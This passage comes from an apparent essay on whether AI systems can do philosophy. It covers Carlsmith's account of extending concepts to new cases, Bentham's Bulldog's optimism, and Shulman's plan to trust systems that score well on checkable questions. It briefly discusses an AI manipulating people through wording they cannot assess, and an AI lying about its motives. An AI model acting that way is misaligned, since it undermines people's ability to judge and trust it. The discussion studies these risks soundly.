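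Testers could also use old disputes that evidence later settled. In 1930, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, but evidence from the sea floor changed the majority view in the 1960s. A tester could give Talkie the arguments available in 1930 and ask how likely the theory was to be true. A system that did well on many such disputes would show that it can judge arguments before the decisive evidence arrives. But the test would have to leave out disputes that evidence hasn't settled, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem and the value of a life.

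### Extending concepts to new cases

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, describes one central task of philosophy as deciding how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. For example, philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but most people would say she didn't know the time. Philosophers can change the definition or ignore the intuition, and they go back and forth until their principles and their judgments of particular cases agree.

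AI systems will have to do much the same. Developers can give a system examples of honest and manipulative behaviour, but it will meet situations unlike any of them. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, particularly in ethics, but that people may still care strongly that a system extends them in ways those people would endorse on reflection. He calls extending concepts in this way human-like philosophy. He expects very advanced systems to be capable of it, and worries more about whether they will do it.

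Carlsmith considers manipulation the most urgent example. A system may be able to predict how a person will respond to every possible wording. If it asks her whether some way of talking to her would be manipulative, its wording may determine her answer. The case may also be too complicated for her to understand, or there may be no time to ask. On Carlsmith's account, 80% confidence that a message isn't manipulative would mean an 80% chance that people would agree after proper reflection. Testers can check this on cases that people understand, but the system's judgment matters most when people don't understand the case.

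Different people might extend the same concept differently even after long reflection, so developers would have to decide whose way to follow. Carlsmith acknowledges this and leaves the choice open, comparing it to the question of whose wishes an AI system should serve. A realist could object that human-like philosophy is the wrong goal, since a system that reasoned exactly as people do might repeat their moral mistakes. Carlsmith allows that the human way may also be the correct one, but he doesn't rely on that. He also doubts whether the lack of an objective answer makes it harder to get good philosophy from AI systems, though he sees some reasons to think so.

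He doesn't think people must solve all of this before they build advanced AI. An AI system doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that lying about its motives or killing people is plainly unacceptable. People could first build systems that avoid such behaviour and then use them to work on the harder questions. He lists the calibration and humility of good forecasters among the related skills that developers could train, so forecasting might help with philosophy even though it wouldn't test philosophical conclusions.

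### The case for optimism

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about finding true answers. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they fail, he thinks they will probably get closer than people do.

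His main argument is that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't come into existence five minutes ago with false traces of a past. He also expects AI systems to surpass people at philosophy, because people's ability to do it was a by-product of evolution selecting for reproduction, but developers can aim for it directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress could be fast once there are many capable systems.

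This argument shows that knowledge without verification is possible, but it is less helpful on disputed questions. Bentham's Bulldog says he knows that a third is the right answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, though he acknowledges that others disagree. Suppose half of all philosophers are 90% confident in a third and the rest are 90% confident in a half. At most half of them can be right, so as a group they are overconfident by at least 40 percentage points. If people are this badly calibrated on hard philosophical questions, an AI system trained on their writing may learn their overconfidence too.

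One plan in the essay relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers use the grades to build better systems, which grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this might stop working at some level, or that equally skilled systems might end up with different moral theories. Graders might also reward the wrong qualities, as raters in the forecasting tournament did when they preferred long explanations. If each generation has a 95% chance of selecting better rather than more impressive reasoning, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is $0.95^{10}$, about 60%.

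The plan he finds most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman and closely resembles the official's inference from forecasts to unsettled judgments. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. Testers would find out which does best on checkable questions in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting. People would then trust the best systems on philosophical questions, or combine the views of several.

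The plan selects for ways of reasoning that affect the checkable answers. Suppose two systems differ only in how much weight they give to the intuition that it is wrong to harm some people to save others. They will make the same forecasts about strikes and solve the same equations, so they will get identical scores. But they may give the minister opposite advice about whether to close the schools.

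Most differences between ways of reasoning are broader than this, and checkable questions can test them. For instance, physicists made progress by giving up the intuition that time passes at the same rate for everyone. A system that learned from such cases to distrust intuitions would do well in physics, where experiments can replace them. In ethics, intuitions may be most of the evidence there is, so the same habit could make the system worse. Bentham's Bulldog raises a similar worry, that good reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. He replies that superintelligent systems may have better intuitions because they would lack common human biases, such as caring too little about very large numbers. But confirming that their intuitions were better would require a way to check moral answers.
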